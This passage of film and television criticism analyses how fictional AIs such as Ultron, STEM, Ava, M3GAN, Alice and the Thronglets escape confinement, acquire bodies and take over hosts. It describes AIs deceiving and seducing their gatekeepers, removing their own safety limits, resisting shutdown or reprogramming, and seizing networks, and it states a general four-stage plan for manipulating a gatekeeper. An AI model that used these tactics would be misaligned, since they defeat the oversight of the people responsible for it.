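Moriarty is content at the end and can no longer hurt anyone, but Picard has lied to him and he is still confined. The best argument for the arrangement is that the alternatives were worse. Nobody knew how to bring him into the real world. Being kept in storage had terrified him, and deleting him would have killed him. He had also taken hostages twice and threatened everyone aboard. In the new device, his program runs continuously and he has Regina for company.

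TrekToday's *Retro Review* defends the ending on these lines, though the reviewer is on Moriarty's side and thinks Picard had forgotten his promise. She argues that Moriarty's sentience is what matters, whatever his surroundings are made of, and that giving him a happy ending redeems the crew. She compares his life to the one Picard leads in "The Inner Light", where a probe makes him live for years in his own mind as a man called Kamin. Picard, however, wakes up and learns that the probe created that life.

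Moriarty had already rejected a life like this. He told Picard that he could not bear to be left "trapped in a world I know to be nothing but illusion", as TrekCore quotes him. Picard has spared him that knowledge, but this answers only his complaint about how he would feel. Moriarty also wanted to explore the actual galaxy, and in the device he will never meet another real person apart from Regina. Everyone else will be like the simulated La Forge, who stands helpless when Data reveals that he is a simulation and wanders off once Picard excuses him.

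Regina's position is worse because Picard uses her to deliver the lie and, by Moriarty's account, she is conscious too. Nobody asks whether she would choose this life. The TrekToday reviewer supposes that Barclay has programmed both of them to die after a reasonable time, so that they don't become suspicious about their long lives. The reviewer means this kindly, but it would give their jailer the right to decide when they die.

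The crew originally promised to look for a way to free Moriarty, but they joke and smile as though the matter is closed, and one viewer on MetaFilter concludes that they have stopped looking. DeCandido points out that the Federation later has a mobile emitter, which lets a holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* live outside the holodeck. Moriarty could use one, but he will never ask because he thinks he is already out. While in storage, he could at least complain, and his complaint brought Picard back to the holodeck.

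Picard was justified in using the false ship to save his own, and leaving Moriarty there was kinder than returning him to storage. Leaving him there permanently is much harder to defend, because a prisoner who doesn't know he is a prisoner depends completely on other people to remember him, and this crew had a poor record of remembering Moriarty.

### Moriarty's return in 2023

The third season of *Star Trek: Picard* leaves Moriarty's fate open. Before it began, Britt thought he had very likely discovered the trick and wanted revenge. According to StarTrek.com's *RECAP*, he appears in the season as part of the security system at Daystrom Station, a secret Starfleet facility that Riker and two companions have broken into. He fires a pistol at them while a violin plays loud, broken notes. Riker says this is not the self-aware Moriarty he knew. He recognises the notes as "Pop Goes the Weasel",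 a tune he once shared with Data, and whistles the ending. Moriarty disappears, and the vault opens to reveal an android that holds part of Data's mind.

Daniel Davis, who played Moriarty all three times, received only his own pages of the script for the third appearance and couldn't make sense of them. After watching the episode, he decided that he was "a figment of whatever powers Data had left", as he says in StarTrek.com's *WARP FIVE*, and that Data was using a familiar face to guide Riker to him. On this reading, Data is the confined mind, and he uses Moriarty to signal to someone who can let him out. The original Moriarty may still be travelling with Regina in Barclay's device.

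### Copies who blackmail the outside world

"USS Callister" (2017), an episode of the British anthology series *Black Mirror*, also puts conscious prisoners on a simulated starship, but they know they are in a simulation. Robert Daly, a programmer, co-founded the company behind the online game *Infinity*. He feels that his colleagues don't respect him, so he steals their DNA and uses it to create digital copies of them in a private version of the game, modelled on his favourite space series. The copies remember their lives outside, so they are effectively uploaded minds, though Daly makes them from DNA. He plays their captain. When the copy of Nanette Cole, a new programmer, refuses to obey him, he removes her face so that she cannot breathe until she gives in.

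Nanette's copy first tries being honest and sends the real Nanette a plea for help in a game invitation, but the real Nanette asks Daly about it and he tells her it is spam. The copies then find a way out through a wormhole, which is the game's connection to an online update. They expect it to delete them, which they prefer to staying. But Daly keeps their DNA at home and could make them again, so they need someone outside the game to steal it.

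Nanette's copy persuades Daly to go swimming with her and leave behind the device that controls the game. The other copies use it to open the real Nanette's online account, where they find sexually explicit pictures of her, and threaten to expose her. The real Nanette obeys their instructions, has a pizza delivered to Daly's flat, and takes the samples while he answers the door. Moriarty had to build a false world to get a code out of Picard, but Nanette's copy doesn't need to deceive the real Nanette, because she shares her memories and knows what would frighten her.

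The copies survive their flight through the wormhole and are free to roam the online game. The game's firewall deletes Daly's private version while he is still connected, trapping his mind, and his body dies in his chair. The copies also blackmail an innocent woman to escape, but viewers are likely to forgive them because Daly has tortured them. Moriarty has a similar excuse for threatening the *Enterprise* because he spent years in storage, although nobody was hurting him on purpose.

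In the sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity" (2025), the crew of digital copies survive by robbing other players and want a private server where nobody can hunt them. They discover that James Walton, the company's chief executive, has kept a digital copy of Daly alone at the centre of the game, making new planets for it. This Daly is a prisoner, but he also controls what the crew need. The real Nanette is in a coma after being hit by a car, and he offers her copy a choice. He can put her mind into the real woman's body, which would erase the crew, or he can build the crew their server. She chooses the server. He then says the choice was a test and he can do both.

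He plans to copy her into the body, which would leave another Nanette behind to keep him company. When she realises this, she insists that he move her instead. He attacks her, and she kills him, which starts the deletion of the whole game. She completes the transfer just in time and wakes in hospital in the real Nanette's body. The rest of the crew are in there with her. They can see through her eyes but can speak to her only through her phone. When they complain, she tells them she is working on a solution and reluctantly puts on a reality show for them.

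## Why do fictional AIs want bodies, and how do they get them?

In "USS Callister: Into Infinity", Nanette's crewmates complain about ending up inside a human body. But many AIs in these stories go to great trouble to get one, for three main reasons.

Some fictional AIs want bodies so they can feel physical sensations. Proteus IV, who fathers a child so that his mind can live in a human body, complains that he has never felt the sun. Others want to act, because a program cannot pick up a tool or open a door that has no motor. The rest want people to accept them as persons, and expect a face to make this easier.

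Each reason calls for a different kind of body. A machine that only wants to act can use anything with hands, such as a robot or a hired mechanic. One that wants to feel needs senses, which writers often assume must belong to a living body. One that wants acceptance has the hardest task, because people may reject it even if its body is perfect.

A machine with a body is also easier to fight than a program copied across a network, because it is in one place, where people can shoot it, lock it up or switch it off. A machine may therefore give up some safety to get a body.

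A fictional AI can get someone to build it a body, which requires winning over or overpowering the maker. It can instead take over a human's body, but then it also has to deal with the person already in it.

### The wrong module in Virtuosity

In Brett Leonard's film *Virtuosity* (1995), the programmer Darrel Lindenmeyer builds a simulated criminal to train police officers in virtual reality. He makes it out of the personalities of serial killers and calls it SID 6.7, for Sadistic, Intelligent, Dangerous. Convicts test the system, including Parker Barnes, a former policeman who killed the terrorist who had murdered his wife and daughter. SID disables the fail-safes and sends another convict into a fatal shock, and the project's director orders Lindenmeyer to shut the program down.

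Lindenmeyer warns SID instead, and SID suggests escaping through a colleague, Clyde Reilly, who has access to the technology for growing synthetic android bodies. Lindenmeyer has also designed Sheila 3.2, a sexually compliant virtual woman, and he persuades Reilly that they could bring her to life. He then swaps her module for SID's. SID wakes up in the new body and kills Reilly.

SID needs both men, but he deceives only Reilly. Lindenmeyer knows what SID is and helps because he cannot bear to lose him. The screenwriter, Eric Bernt, compared Lindenmeyer to Dr Frankenstein, obsessed with protecting his creation whatever the consequences. Reilly believes he is making a companion who will do as she is told. Leonard had turned down other virtual reality scripts because they relied on cybersex, which he didn't think could sustain a whole film. This film uses it in only one scene, but SID's escape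 depends on it.

SID already has victims in the simulation, but he wants a body so that he can kill real people in front of an audience. Once he has one, he takes hostages at a nightclub and later seizes a television studio. Barnes destroys the body on the studio roof before learning where SID has hidden a kidnapped girl, but SID survives in his module. The police put the module back into virtual reality and let him think he is still in the real city, so that he gives away the hiding place. Picard had played the same trick on Moriarty two years earlier, but SID, unlike Moriarty, finds out and flies into a rage. Once the girl is safe, Barnes destroys the module.

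### Ultron's peace

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), written and directed by Joss Whedon, Ultron begins as a program to defend the planet. Tony Stark, the inventor who fights as Iron Man, hopes it will let his team of superheroes, the Avengers, retire. He and the scientist Bruce Banner find an artificial intelligence inside the gem of a captured sceptre and secretly try to use it to complete the program. After many failed attempts they leave for a party, and JARVIS, the AI that runs Stark's house and laboratory, continues the tests.

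Ultron wakes up with no human in the room. JARVIS explains that Ultron is a peacekeeping program. Ultron reads the files on the Avengers and on human history, and within minutes he attacks JARVIS, builds a crude body out of damaged robots and interrupts the Avengers' party. They smash the body, but he has already escaped through the internet, and one of his robots has taken the sceptre. He never has to persuade anyone to let him out. Stark and Banner had relied on the program not working yet, so they had not prepared for it to start.

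Ultron's purpose is peace, and he concludes that people prevent it. At the party he blames the Avengers for bringing violence wherever they go and says that their extinction is the way to peace. Later he extends this to everyone, admiring the meteors that wiped out life on Earth and let it start again, and arguing that humanity should improve or make way for something better. A world without people would have no wars, so his plan satisfies the instruction if "peace" means only the absence of fighting. Stark left out his reason for wanting peace, which was to keep people alive. Colossus also took such an order too literally, but it kept most of its subjects alive.

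Misunderstood instructions explain only part of Ultron's behaviour. He also resents Stark, his creator. When the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue remarks that he sounds like Stark, Ultron cuts off Klaue's arm. He is theatrical, easily hurt and determined to win his argument with Stark, which a machine seeking only the most efficient route to peace would not need to do.

Ultron wants a better body even though he can already act. He has taken over a factory in the fictional country of Sokovia, where he builds an army of robots and several stronger bodies for himself. The body he most wants would combine vibranium, an extremely tough metal, with synthetic living tissue and the gem from the sceptre. It would make him more powerful and also something other than Stark's machine. He seems to want to be the first of the beings that replace humanity, and another suit of armour wouldn't make him one.

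Ultron gets help in three ways. He pays Klaue for the vibranium. He recruits the twins Pietro and Wanda Maximoff, whose parents died when one of Stark's weapons hit their home. Their grievance is real, so he can manipulate them mostly with the truth, as long as he hides what he plans to do after beating Stark. He takes control of Helen Cho, the scientist whose technology can make living tissue, by touching her with the sceptre, which leaves its victim no choice, like the receivers in *The Invisible Boy*. She then builds the body for him in Seoul.

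Ultron's new body ruins his plan because it lets Wanda read his mind, which she couldn't do while he was made of metal. As he uploads himself into the living tissue, she sees the end of the human race in his thoughts. She confronts him, and he says people will have every chance to improve. When she asks what happens if they don't, he answers, "Ask Noah." Wanda breaks the sceptre's hold on Cho, who stops the upload, and the twins leave Ultron.

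Three of the Avengers capture the unfinished body. Stark and Banner upload JARVIS into it, who has survived by hiding in the internet and has been keeping Ultron away from the nuclear launch codes. They are again putting a mind into a powerful machine without the rest of the team's agreement, which starts a fight, but this time they are lucky. Thor brings the body to life with lightning, creating a new person called Vision. The others are not sure what he is until he picks up Thor's hammer, which only the worthy can lift. They then accept him in the body Ultron designed, though no body could have won Ultron their acceptance.

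At the start of the last battle, in Sokovia, Vision also takes hold of Ultron and shuts him out of the internet. Until then, losing a body has barely hurt Ultron. Now he exists only in the robots around him, so the Avengers can kill him by destroying them all.

Ultron has built a machine that lifts much of Sokovia's capital into the air so that he can drop it like a meteor. Pietro dies shielding another Avenger from gunfire, and Wanda leaves her post beside the machine to destroy Ultron's main body in revenge. While she is gone, one of Ultron's robots makes the city fall, but Stark and Thor shatter it before it lands. Vision finds the last robot in the woods and tells Ultron that Ultron is afraid of death, which he feared less when he had spare bodies.

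### M3GAN asks for a new body

Gerard Johnstone's *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) has the most straightforward request for a body in this group. M3GAN is a doll-like robot that the roboticist Gemma built to look after her orphaned niece, Cady. In the first film, *M3GAN* (2022), she became murderously protective and lost her body. Two years later, Gemma campaigns for AI regulation. According to *Time*, FBI agents break into her home, and Gemma learns that M3GAN's mind has survived. The army has also used M3GAN's stolen design to build a robot soldier, AMELIA, which has apparently escaped.

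Reviewers differ on where M3GAN has been. KQED places her in cloud networks, while Scraps from the Loft's *M3GAN 2.0 (2025)* says she had a backup in Gemma's smart home. She offers to help stop AMELIA if Gemma gives her a body. She states her terms openly, and both sides would get something they want. But she has chosen a moment when Gemma badly needs her, after secretly watching the family for two years.

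Gemma is more careful than Stark. When M3GAN asks for a body, Gemma confines her in Moxie, a small companion robot that can talk but can't hurt anyone, and makes her prove herself first. This lets Gemma test M3GAN's help without giving her the strength to do much harm, as long as M3GAN exists nowhere else. Gemma can't be sure of that, because M3GAN makes backups.

Cady argues for trusting M3GAN, telling her aunt Gemma that "everyone deserves a second chance" (quoted by KQED). M3GAN says she regrets what she did, and Cady urges her to help because it is right, not because she is programmed to. M3GAN has also built a bunker under the house and stocked it with supplies for the family, which suggests that she cares about them and never stopped making plans on their behalf. Gemma and her colleagues eventually build the new body.

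M3GAN needs a body to fight AMELIA, but she also wants the family to believe in her feelings. BFI's *M3GAN 2.0* describes an argument between her and Gemma over whether an AI can only fake empathy. M3GAN tries to settle it by singing Kate Bush's "This Woman's Work", and Gemma begs her to stop before the chorus. The song can't prove that M3GAN feels empathy, because a machine faking it would choose the same song. AMELIA targets M3GAN's desire to be believed when she tells her, "You're not family to them. You're just the help."

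AMELIA turns out to be a mindless drone controlled by Christian, a cybersecurity expert and Gemma's partner in the campaign, who is using her to frighten world leaders into getting rid of AI. When Gemma refuses to join him, he disables both robots and has a neural implant put into her so that he can control her too. But M3GAN has already uploaded herself into the implant, and she helps Gemma escape. BFI traces this shared body to *Upgrade*. In *M3GAN 2.0*, however, it is a human who wants to control the woman, and the AI in her head takes her side and then leaves.

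Damage to AMELIA makes her reboot with a mind of her own, and she decides to wipe out humanity. She wants to merge with a dangerous AI from the 1980s, whose makers have kept its motherboard isolated in a vault. The lock reads the shape of Christian's hand, so she kills him and takes the hand. M3GAN tackles AMELIA, and Gemma triggers a failsafe in M3GAN's arm. It releases an electromagnetic pulse that destroys both robots and the motherboard. M3GAN survives her sacrifice because she left another backup on Gemma's computer, and she is again in the house without a body.

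### The Puppet Master asks for asylum

In Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), set in Japan in 2029, many people already have manufactured bodies. People can replace almost any part of themselves and connect their brains to the network. They call a person's consciousness a "ghost" and the body a "shell". Major Motoko Kusanagi, who leads an assault team for a security agency called Section 9, has very little left of the body she was born with.

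In *Ghost in the Shell*, Major Motoko Kusanagi is hunting the Puppet Master, a hacker who breaks into people's brains and uses them. One of his victims, a garbage collector, thinks he is hacking into a computer to deal with his wife, but he has no wife. The Puppet Master gave him false memories of a family so that he would have a reason to do the work. This is cruel, because the man later learns from the police that the daughter he loves never existed.

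The Puppet Master is Project 2501, a program that a rival agency, Section 6, created for political operations. It became conscious while moving through the networks. It could not escape Section 6's network, so it took over a factory's machines, had them assemble a cyborg body and downloaded itself into it. The body then walked onto a motorway, and a truck hit it. When Section 9 examines what is left, the head of Section 6 arrives and says that his people lured the hacker inside. The damaged body wakes up, declares itself a living being and asks for political asylum.

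The request would make the Puppet Master a defector, and a government that granted it would have to admit that Section 6 was holding a person. The Puppet Master makes the request as a prisoner, with its body in pieces on a laboratory table. When accused of being only a program designed to preserve itself, it replies that the same could be true of human DNA. An agent from Section 6 steals the body before anyone can rule on this.

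Kusanagi goes after it and fights a tank alone, which tears most of her body apart. Her partner, Batou, saves her and connects her brain to the Puppet Master's. The Puppet Master tells her he wants to merge with her. He can copy himself, but the copies would all be alike, so one virus could destroy them all. He wants to have varied offspring and to die, as living things do, and he thinks he can do both if he and Kusanagi become a new individual in her mortal brain.

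His motive is a strange version of the wish to be a person. Acceptance by the authorities would help him, but he does not yet meet his own standard for being alive. Most escaped programs fear destruction and make copies of themselves, but he thinks copying is what keeps him from being alive.

Kusanagi agrees, just before snipers from Section 6 destroy the Puppet Master's body. Batou shields her head, and she wakes up at his safe house in a child-sized body. She tells him that she is now a combination of the Major and the Puppet Master, and no longer either one. She then leaves to decide where to go.

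### STEM's plan in Upgrade

Leigh Whannell's *Upgrade* (2018) looks for most of its length like a revenge film. Grey Trace, a car mechanic paralysed in an attack that killed his wife, gets back the use of his limbs through an implanted chip called STEM and hunts the killers with its help. The ending changes the meaning of nearly everything before it. In the order in which it happened, the story goes like this:

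1. **STEM takes over its inventor.** Eron Keen, a famous technologist, invents a chip that can control a person's movements. STEM wants to become human, and it gradually comes to dominate every part of Eron's life until he does what it orders.
2. **It finds a host.** Grey restores old cars, and Eron is one of his customers. When Grey and his wife, Asha, deliver a car to Eron's house in 2046, Eron shows them the chip.
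3. **Eron hires men to paralyse Grey.** On the way home, the couple's automated car goes out of control and crashes. Four attackers murder Asha, and a bullet in the neck severs Grey's spinal cord. The attackers' leader, Fisk, later says that his job was only to paralyse Grey so that he could receive the implant.
4. **Eron offers the cure.** Grey spends months in a wheelchair and tries to kill himself. Eron then persuades him to have the operation and makes him sign an agreement to go on pretending that he is paralysed.
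5. **STEM offers revenge.** It speaks inside Grey's head for the first time while he is watching drone footage of the murder, and it identifies one of the men, Serk Brantner. When Serk attacks Grey in his house, STEM asks for control of his body, and Grey agrees. STEM kills Serk easily. Later Grey lets it torture a second man, Tolan, who gives up Fisk's name before he dies.
6. **A hacker removes its limits.** Grey's body begins to fail, and STEM tells him that Eron is trying to shut it down from a distance. It directs him to a hacker called Jamie, who removes the chip's input guard. STEM no longer needs his permission.
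7. **STEM stops asking.** It reveals this only when Grey wants to give up the hunt. It makes him drive to Fisk and, on the way, sends an automated car into Cortez, the detective who is following them. Grey taunts Fisk about the death of Serk, his brother, and STEM uses the opening to kill him.
8. **It gets rid of Eron and Grey.** Messages on Fisk's phone lead Grey to Eron's house, where Eron confesses that STEM has been giving the orders. STEM kills him. Grey fights for control of his own body, stabs himself in the hand and seems to shoot himself. Then his mind gives way.

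STEM gets most of what it needs by creating a dreadful situation and then offering Grey the way out. Its offers are real, since he does walk again and the men it finds for him did kill Asha. Because of the secrecy agreement protecting Eron's invention, nobody around Grey knows there is a second mind in his body. His supposed paralysis also gives him an alibi when a police drone films his wheelchair near Serk's house.

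Grey's revenge also removes evidence, because the men he kills could have told the police who hired them. He is right to think he is getting closer to the people behind the attack, and STEM can supply the clues so quickly because it already knows who they are. By the time Grey reaches Eron, almost everyone who took part in the plan is dead.

Eron's behavior is hard to explain. He seems surprised when Grey tells him that STEM talks, and he later tries to switch it off, although he has supposedly been obeying it for a long time. He may be making a last attempt to stop STEM while it is away from the house. Or STEM may have ordered the shutdown so that Grey would have only a few minutes to get the guard removed and no time to ask what it was for. Either way, Grey has the guard removed under pressure from a danger that only STEM has described to him.

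At the end, Grey wakes up in a hospital bed and can move. Asha is beside him and tells him he has been unconscious for two days, since their car crashed. He believes her, but his body is still in Eron's house. There, STEM tells Cortez that the strain has broken Grey's mind, as it intended from the start, and left his body free, then shoots her and walks out.

In *Neuromancer*, Case is also offered a dead woman's company in an imaginary place, but he knows where he is and refuses, whereas Grey doesn't know there is anything to refuse. The film sets this up in the hacker's building, where people lie connected to virtual reality for days and Jamie explains that the false world hurts less than the real one. Grey, who dislikes computers, can't understand why anyone would choose it.

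STEM's claim that it planned everything deserves some suspicion, because it makes the claim after it has won, and the plan was riskier than a careful machine would have wanted. Grey might have died when he tried to kill himself, and Fisk, whose own implants make him faster, nearly beats them both. Grey's mother, Pamela, also knows about STEM and is still alive, so at least one person could recognise that Grey is not himself.

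Whannell shows the loss of control long before the plot explains it. Logan Marshall-Green, who plays Grey, based his movements under STEM's control on a robot from the video game *Overwatch*. In the fights he carried a phone whose motion sensor guided the camera, so the picture tilts when he does. He often looks appalled at what his hands are doing. In 2020, Whannell was developing a television sequel in which the government uses an evolved STEM in a new host to fight crime.

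### One man and a broadcast

STEM needs one body, while the creatures in "Plaything", a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror* written by Charlie Brooker, use one man to enter everyone's body.

In 1994 Cameron Walker, a shy reviewer for the magazine *PC Zone*, visits the programmer Colin Ritman to see a new game. Colin says its small yellow creatures, called Thronglets, are the first conscious digital life. Cameron steals a copy. After taking LSD with Lump, a drug dealer who often sleeps at his flat, he finds he can understand the Thronglets' chirping, and he buys equipment to talk to them. Meanwhile Colin, rightly worried, has a breakdown and wipes the code from his company's computers, but the stolen copy is already running in Cameron's flat.

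While Cameron is out, Lump finds the game and tortures and kills the creatures for fun. Cameron comes home and strangles him. Cameron then devotes his life to the Thronglets, partly to show them that people can be kind. For forty years he scavenges computer parts to expand their world, and he operates on himself to put a port in his skull so that they can live in his brain too.

Cameron tells this story to the police in 2034, after they arrest him for shoplifting and connect him to Lump's murder. He seems to have got arrested deliberately, because it puts him in front of a camera connected to the government's central computer. He then needs only a pen and paper. The detective, Kano, is reluctant to provide them, but a colleague assessing Cameron's mental state persuades him to. Cameron draws a circular symbol and holds it up to the camera. The symbol is a program that the Thronglets use to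 take over the central computer and send a signal through the emergency broadcast system.

The pen shows how hard it is to recognise what a confined machine needs. The police take everything dangerous away from Cameron, then give him a pen because they see it as a way for a disturbed man to draw, not as a communication line. They believe Cameron is the prisoner and don't know that they are the machine's gatekeepers.

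It is unclear how far the Thronglets have manipulated Cameron. They are cute and helpless, and he was lonely, which would have been enough to make him care for them without any scheme. Brooker drew on his own devotion to a Tamagotchi, a toy pet that dies if neglected, and on the 1996 game *Creatures*. The Thronglets also had reason to fear people after what Lump did. But for forty years Cameron has heard their wishes through a language nobody else can check, and each wish has required him to give them more computing power and more of himself.

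### What did the hosts agree to?

Kusanagi comes closest to giving real consent. The Puppet Master tells her what he wants and what the merger will do, and when she asks whether she will still be herself afterwards, he admits that he can't promise it, so she can weigh the risk. Her freedom to refuse is much weaker, because he has been studying her without her knowledge, her body is in pieces and snipers are on their way. But he did not create the last two problems to get her agreement, and he gives up his separate existence too.

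Grey also agrees, in writing. He understands that the chip will move his limbs, and he gives STEM permission before the first fight. But he doesn't know that the people offering to repair his spine arranged for him to be shot, and no patient could properly consent to an operation without being told that. STEM then uses his permission to reach a point where it can act without it. The followers Will Caster heals in *Transcendence* make a similar bad bargain, since their cure lets him speak and act through them, but he did not cause their illnesses.

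The public in "Plaything" has no say. Cameron says the Thronglets will merge with people and end conflict, but the episode stops before anyone can find out whether he is right. He cannot consent for everyone else, and people who doubt the Thronglets have no way to opt out. This objection holds even if the Thronglets are kind. Ultron also promised peace, but his victims would at least have known that he was attacking them.

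Gemma does not agree to having M3GAN in her head either, but few viewers will hold it against M3GAN. She enters an implant that Christian has forced on Gemma, helps Gemma get away from him and then returns to her own body. In Koontz's rewritten novel, Proteus drives the convict Shenk to exhaustion, and Shenk never regains control of his body. When an AI has no time to ask permission, the host's best protection is that the AI will leave afterward.

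The Thronglets show no sign of leaving. When the signal sounds, everyone in the police station and across the city falls to the ground except Cameron, who smiles and holds out his hand to the detective.

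## How do seduction and sympathy open the door?

In *Ex Machina*, Ava can only talk to her one visitor, so she has to make him want to let her out. She can't pay for what she needs, as Ultron could for his metal, or have a man shot, as STEM could.

Seduction of this kind is a plan with four stages. The machine finds out what the gatekeeper lacks, offers it to him, and isolates him from colleagues who might warn him. Finally, it lets him think the release is his own idea, because people defend their own plans and are suspicious of other people's. The stages can overlap or come in a different order, and the machine can appeal to pity instead of sexual desire.

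### Six conversations through glass

*Ex Machina* uses on-screen titles to number Caleb's sessions with Ava. In the first, she mostly answers his questions, but she also tells him she has never met anyone except Nathan and asks whether he will come back tomorrow.

In the second session Caleb suggests that Ava draw something specific. When she asks what, he says it is her decision and he is interested to see what she'll choose. She later complains that he is learning about her while she learns nothing about him, which is no basis for a friendship. He asks where he should start, and she repeats his own words back to him. Caleb later tells Nathan that this joke is the best sign of intelligence he has seen, because she could make it only if she was aware of both their minds. The joke also reverses the interview, and Ava learns what Caleb lacks. In the dialogue on Scraps from the Loft, he tells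 her that he is single, that he has no brothers or sisters, and that his parents died in a car crash when he was fifteen. He was in the back seat and spent nearly a year in hospital.

Ava then asks Caleb whether he likes Nathan, whether Nathan is his friend, and whether he is a good one. Caleb grows less sure with each answer. When the power fails, shutting off Nathan's cameras and microphones, she tells Caleb that Nathan isn't his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she is talking innocently about making a list of books they both know. At dinner Nathan asks what happened during the power cut, and Caleb says nothing did. Although Ava never asked him to keep her secret, he has sided with her against his employer because of a warning he can't check.

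In the third session, Ava asks Caleb to close his eyes and puts on clothes. She says this is what she would wear on a date with him. Nathan's version of the test depends on Caleb seeing that she is a machine, and the clothes cover much of the machinery. She asks whether he is attracted to her and says she can already tell from his face that he is. She says that at night she wonders if he is watching her on the cameras, and hopes that he is. Caleb has been watching her, and she makes this feel like something they share.

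Caleb is suspicious and asks Nathan whether he programmed Ava to flirt as a distraction, the way a magician might use an attractive assistant. Nathan replies that her flirting isn't an algorithm, and that she has a crush on Caleb because he is the first man she has met besides Nathan, who is "like her dad".

In the fourth session Caleb tells Ava a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black and white room. When someone opens the door and she sees a blue sky, she learns what colour feels like. Caleb explains that the computer is Mary in the room and the human is Mary when she walks out. Ava has never left her own room, and he has given her the idea that leaving it would make her human. During the next power cut she admits that she causes them. Nathan had mentioned on Caleb's first night that the cuts had started recently,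 so she had probably learned to cause them before she had anyone to talk to in private.

The appeal to pity comes in the fifth session. Ava says she will test Caleb this time and will know if he lies, then catches him lying about his favourite colour. She asks if he is a good person, and he says he thinks so. Then she asks what will happen to her if she fails his test. Caleb answers that it isn't up to him. She asks why it is up to anyone, and whether he has people who test him and might switch him off. He has just called himself a good person, so it is hard for him to do nothing. Ava then cuts the power and tells him she wants to be with him.

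By the sixth session, Nathan has told Caleb that he will wipe Ava's memory. Caleb waits for the power to fail, tells Ava not to talk, and says that Nathan is going to reprogram her, which is the same as killing her. She says, "Caleb, you have to help me," only after hearing this, when he has already decided to. She has never asked him to open the door in their six conversations. Caleb supplies the plan and the time, and she only has to cut the power at ten o'clock.

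After the escape, the film labels one more scene as a session. Caleb wakes on the floor where Nathan knocked him out, and Ava asks, "Will you stay here?" He waits while she repairs herself with arms and skin from older robots. Then she walks out through a glass door that locks behind her, trapping Caleb, who had planned to leave Nathan locked in the house. SF Encyclopedia's *ex machina film* compares Caleb to "a butterfly in a bell jar".

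### What Nathan was testing

When Caleb asks what the real test was, Nathan answers, "You." He wanted to know whether Ava could use a person to escape. Earlier, when Caleb guessed that the staff lottery was fake, Nathan flattered him by saying he had looked for the most talented coder in the company. Now Nathan admits that he chose Caleb based on his internet searches, which showed a good kid with a moral compass, no family and no girlfriend. Caleb asks whether Nathan based Ava's face on the pornography he had looked at, and Nathan doesn't deny it.

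Nathan had therefore done much of the seducing before Ava spoke. He also helped Ava turn Caleb against him. After the fourth session he tore up one of her drawings, knowing Caleb could see it on the cameras. He says this gave her an example of his cruelty to show Caleb, and it distracted them both while he planted a battery-powered camera in her room.

All this help weakens Nathan's claim that Ava's success proves "true AI", because a less capable machine might have passed the same test. Nathan picked a lonely man, gave Ava a face the man would probably like, played the villain and announced a deadline. Ava still had to notice and use these advantages, and nothing suggests that Nathan taught her to cause the power cuts.

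Caleb worries that Ava's interest in him is only programming. In response, Nathan shows him a painting by Jackson Pollock, who let his hand move without deliberate control, and asks what would have happened if Pollock had refused to paint anything until he knew exactly why he was doing it. Caleb says that Pollock would never have made a single mark. Nathan argues that nobody chooses the causes of their own desires. He says that nature or upbringing programmed Caleb to be attracted to women, so Ava's attraction to men needn't be fake just because a programmer put it there.

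### Maeve's written escape

The first season of *Westworld* (2016) raises the same problem about the wish to escape. Jonathan Nolan, the creator of *Person of Interest*, developed the series with Lisa Joy from Michael Crichton's film. Robots called hosts play characters in a Western theme park, where guests can kill them. One host, Maeve Millay, runs the brothel in the park's largest town. She wakes up in the underground workshops and talks to Felix, one of the technicians who repair damaged hosts. She can't ask to see him again, so she repeatedly gets herself killed in the park to be sent back for repair.

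Felix tells Maeve that her whole world is artificial. His colleague Sylvester finds out and threatens to report him, but Maeve uses persuasion and threats to get both men to work for her. They also have a reason to keep quiet, since both have broken the rules. She has them raise her intelligence and her tolerance for pain. When they look at her settings, they discover that somebody else has already changed them in secret.

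Maeve later gains the power to command other hosts with her voice. When the park's staff bring her in for analysis, she truthfully tells Bernard, who is examining her, that he is a host too, and he lets her go back. She then recruits two more hosts, Hector and Armistice, and sets out with them and Felix.

On her way out, Maeve finds Bernard again, and he tells her that her desire to escape is part of her programming. Reactor's reviewer says the scripted event is titled "Escape" and credits it to Robert Ford, who runs the park. Maeve refuses to believe it and keeps going. Hector's programming stops him at the lift, and Digital Trends reports that she has decided not to override it because she prefers her independence. Maeve, who remembers a daughter of her own from an earlier role, boards the train out of the park, sees a mother with her daughter, and gets off.

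Maeve manipulates Felix and Sylvester while being manipulated herself by whoever scripted her escape. The technicians are human, so nobody could script their responses, and the plan could work only if the writer correctly judged how two nervous employees would react to her, much as Nathan judged Caleb. In effect the writer also manipulated the technicians, who could not have discovered this by questioning Maeve because she didn't know about it.

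The script doesn't excuse Maeve's threats, since a spy who follows orders still deceives people. But it makes her escape poor evidence of a free mind, even though Nathan would have counted it as proof. Getting off the train is better evidence, because she does it against the wish Bernard says somebody gave her, but it isn't conclusive, since the park also gave her the daughter. Nathan would say this doesn't matter, because human parents don't choose to love their children either.

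### The reset in Subservience

In S.K. Dale's film *Subservience* (2024), a beautiful household android seduces her owner only after he has removed her limits for another reason. Nick, a construction foreman with two small children, buys the android, Alice, while his wife, Maggie, is in hospital waiting for a heart transplant. Alice can move around freely and is confined only by the rules in her software.

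One night in *Subservience*, before they have sex, Nick wants company. He asks Alice to watch *Casablanca* with him as if for the first time and tells her to delete any memory of it. According to The Cinemaholic's *Subservience Ending, Explained*, she replies that he will have to reset her manually. He doesn't know that the reset will let her override key protocols.

Whether Alice planned the reset is less clear. Ostby (2024), in *Subservience Ending Explained*, writes that she "coaxed" Nick into it. In Moria Reviews' *Subservience (2024)*, she asks him to delete several memory files and then reboot her. But Nick raised the subject, and in The Cinemaholic's account she only tells him how to do what he has asked. Her later actions are more clearly deliberate. According to High On Films, the reset bypasses her ethical protocols, including a "civility quotient", and engineers eventually find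 that she has altered her own memory code and wiped key commands. A critic in the student newspaper Felix mocks the manufacturer for not realising that one press of a reset button could make its products sentient. The sentience is far-fetched, but a reset could plausibly clear a safety setting by accident.

Alice is meant to keep Nick, her "primary user", happy, which she judges largely by his pulse. She offers him sex to relieve his stress. He resists until Alice, having worked out that he misses his wife, Maggie, speaks in Maggie's voice and, in Ostby's account, wears her clothes. The sex doesn't remove any more of Alice's limits, but it helps her divide the family. When Maggie comes home after her operation, Alice lets her know about the sex. While the couple argue, Alice tries to drown their baby, whom she regards as a burden on Nick. She has already killed Monty, a former colleague who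 threatened Nick.

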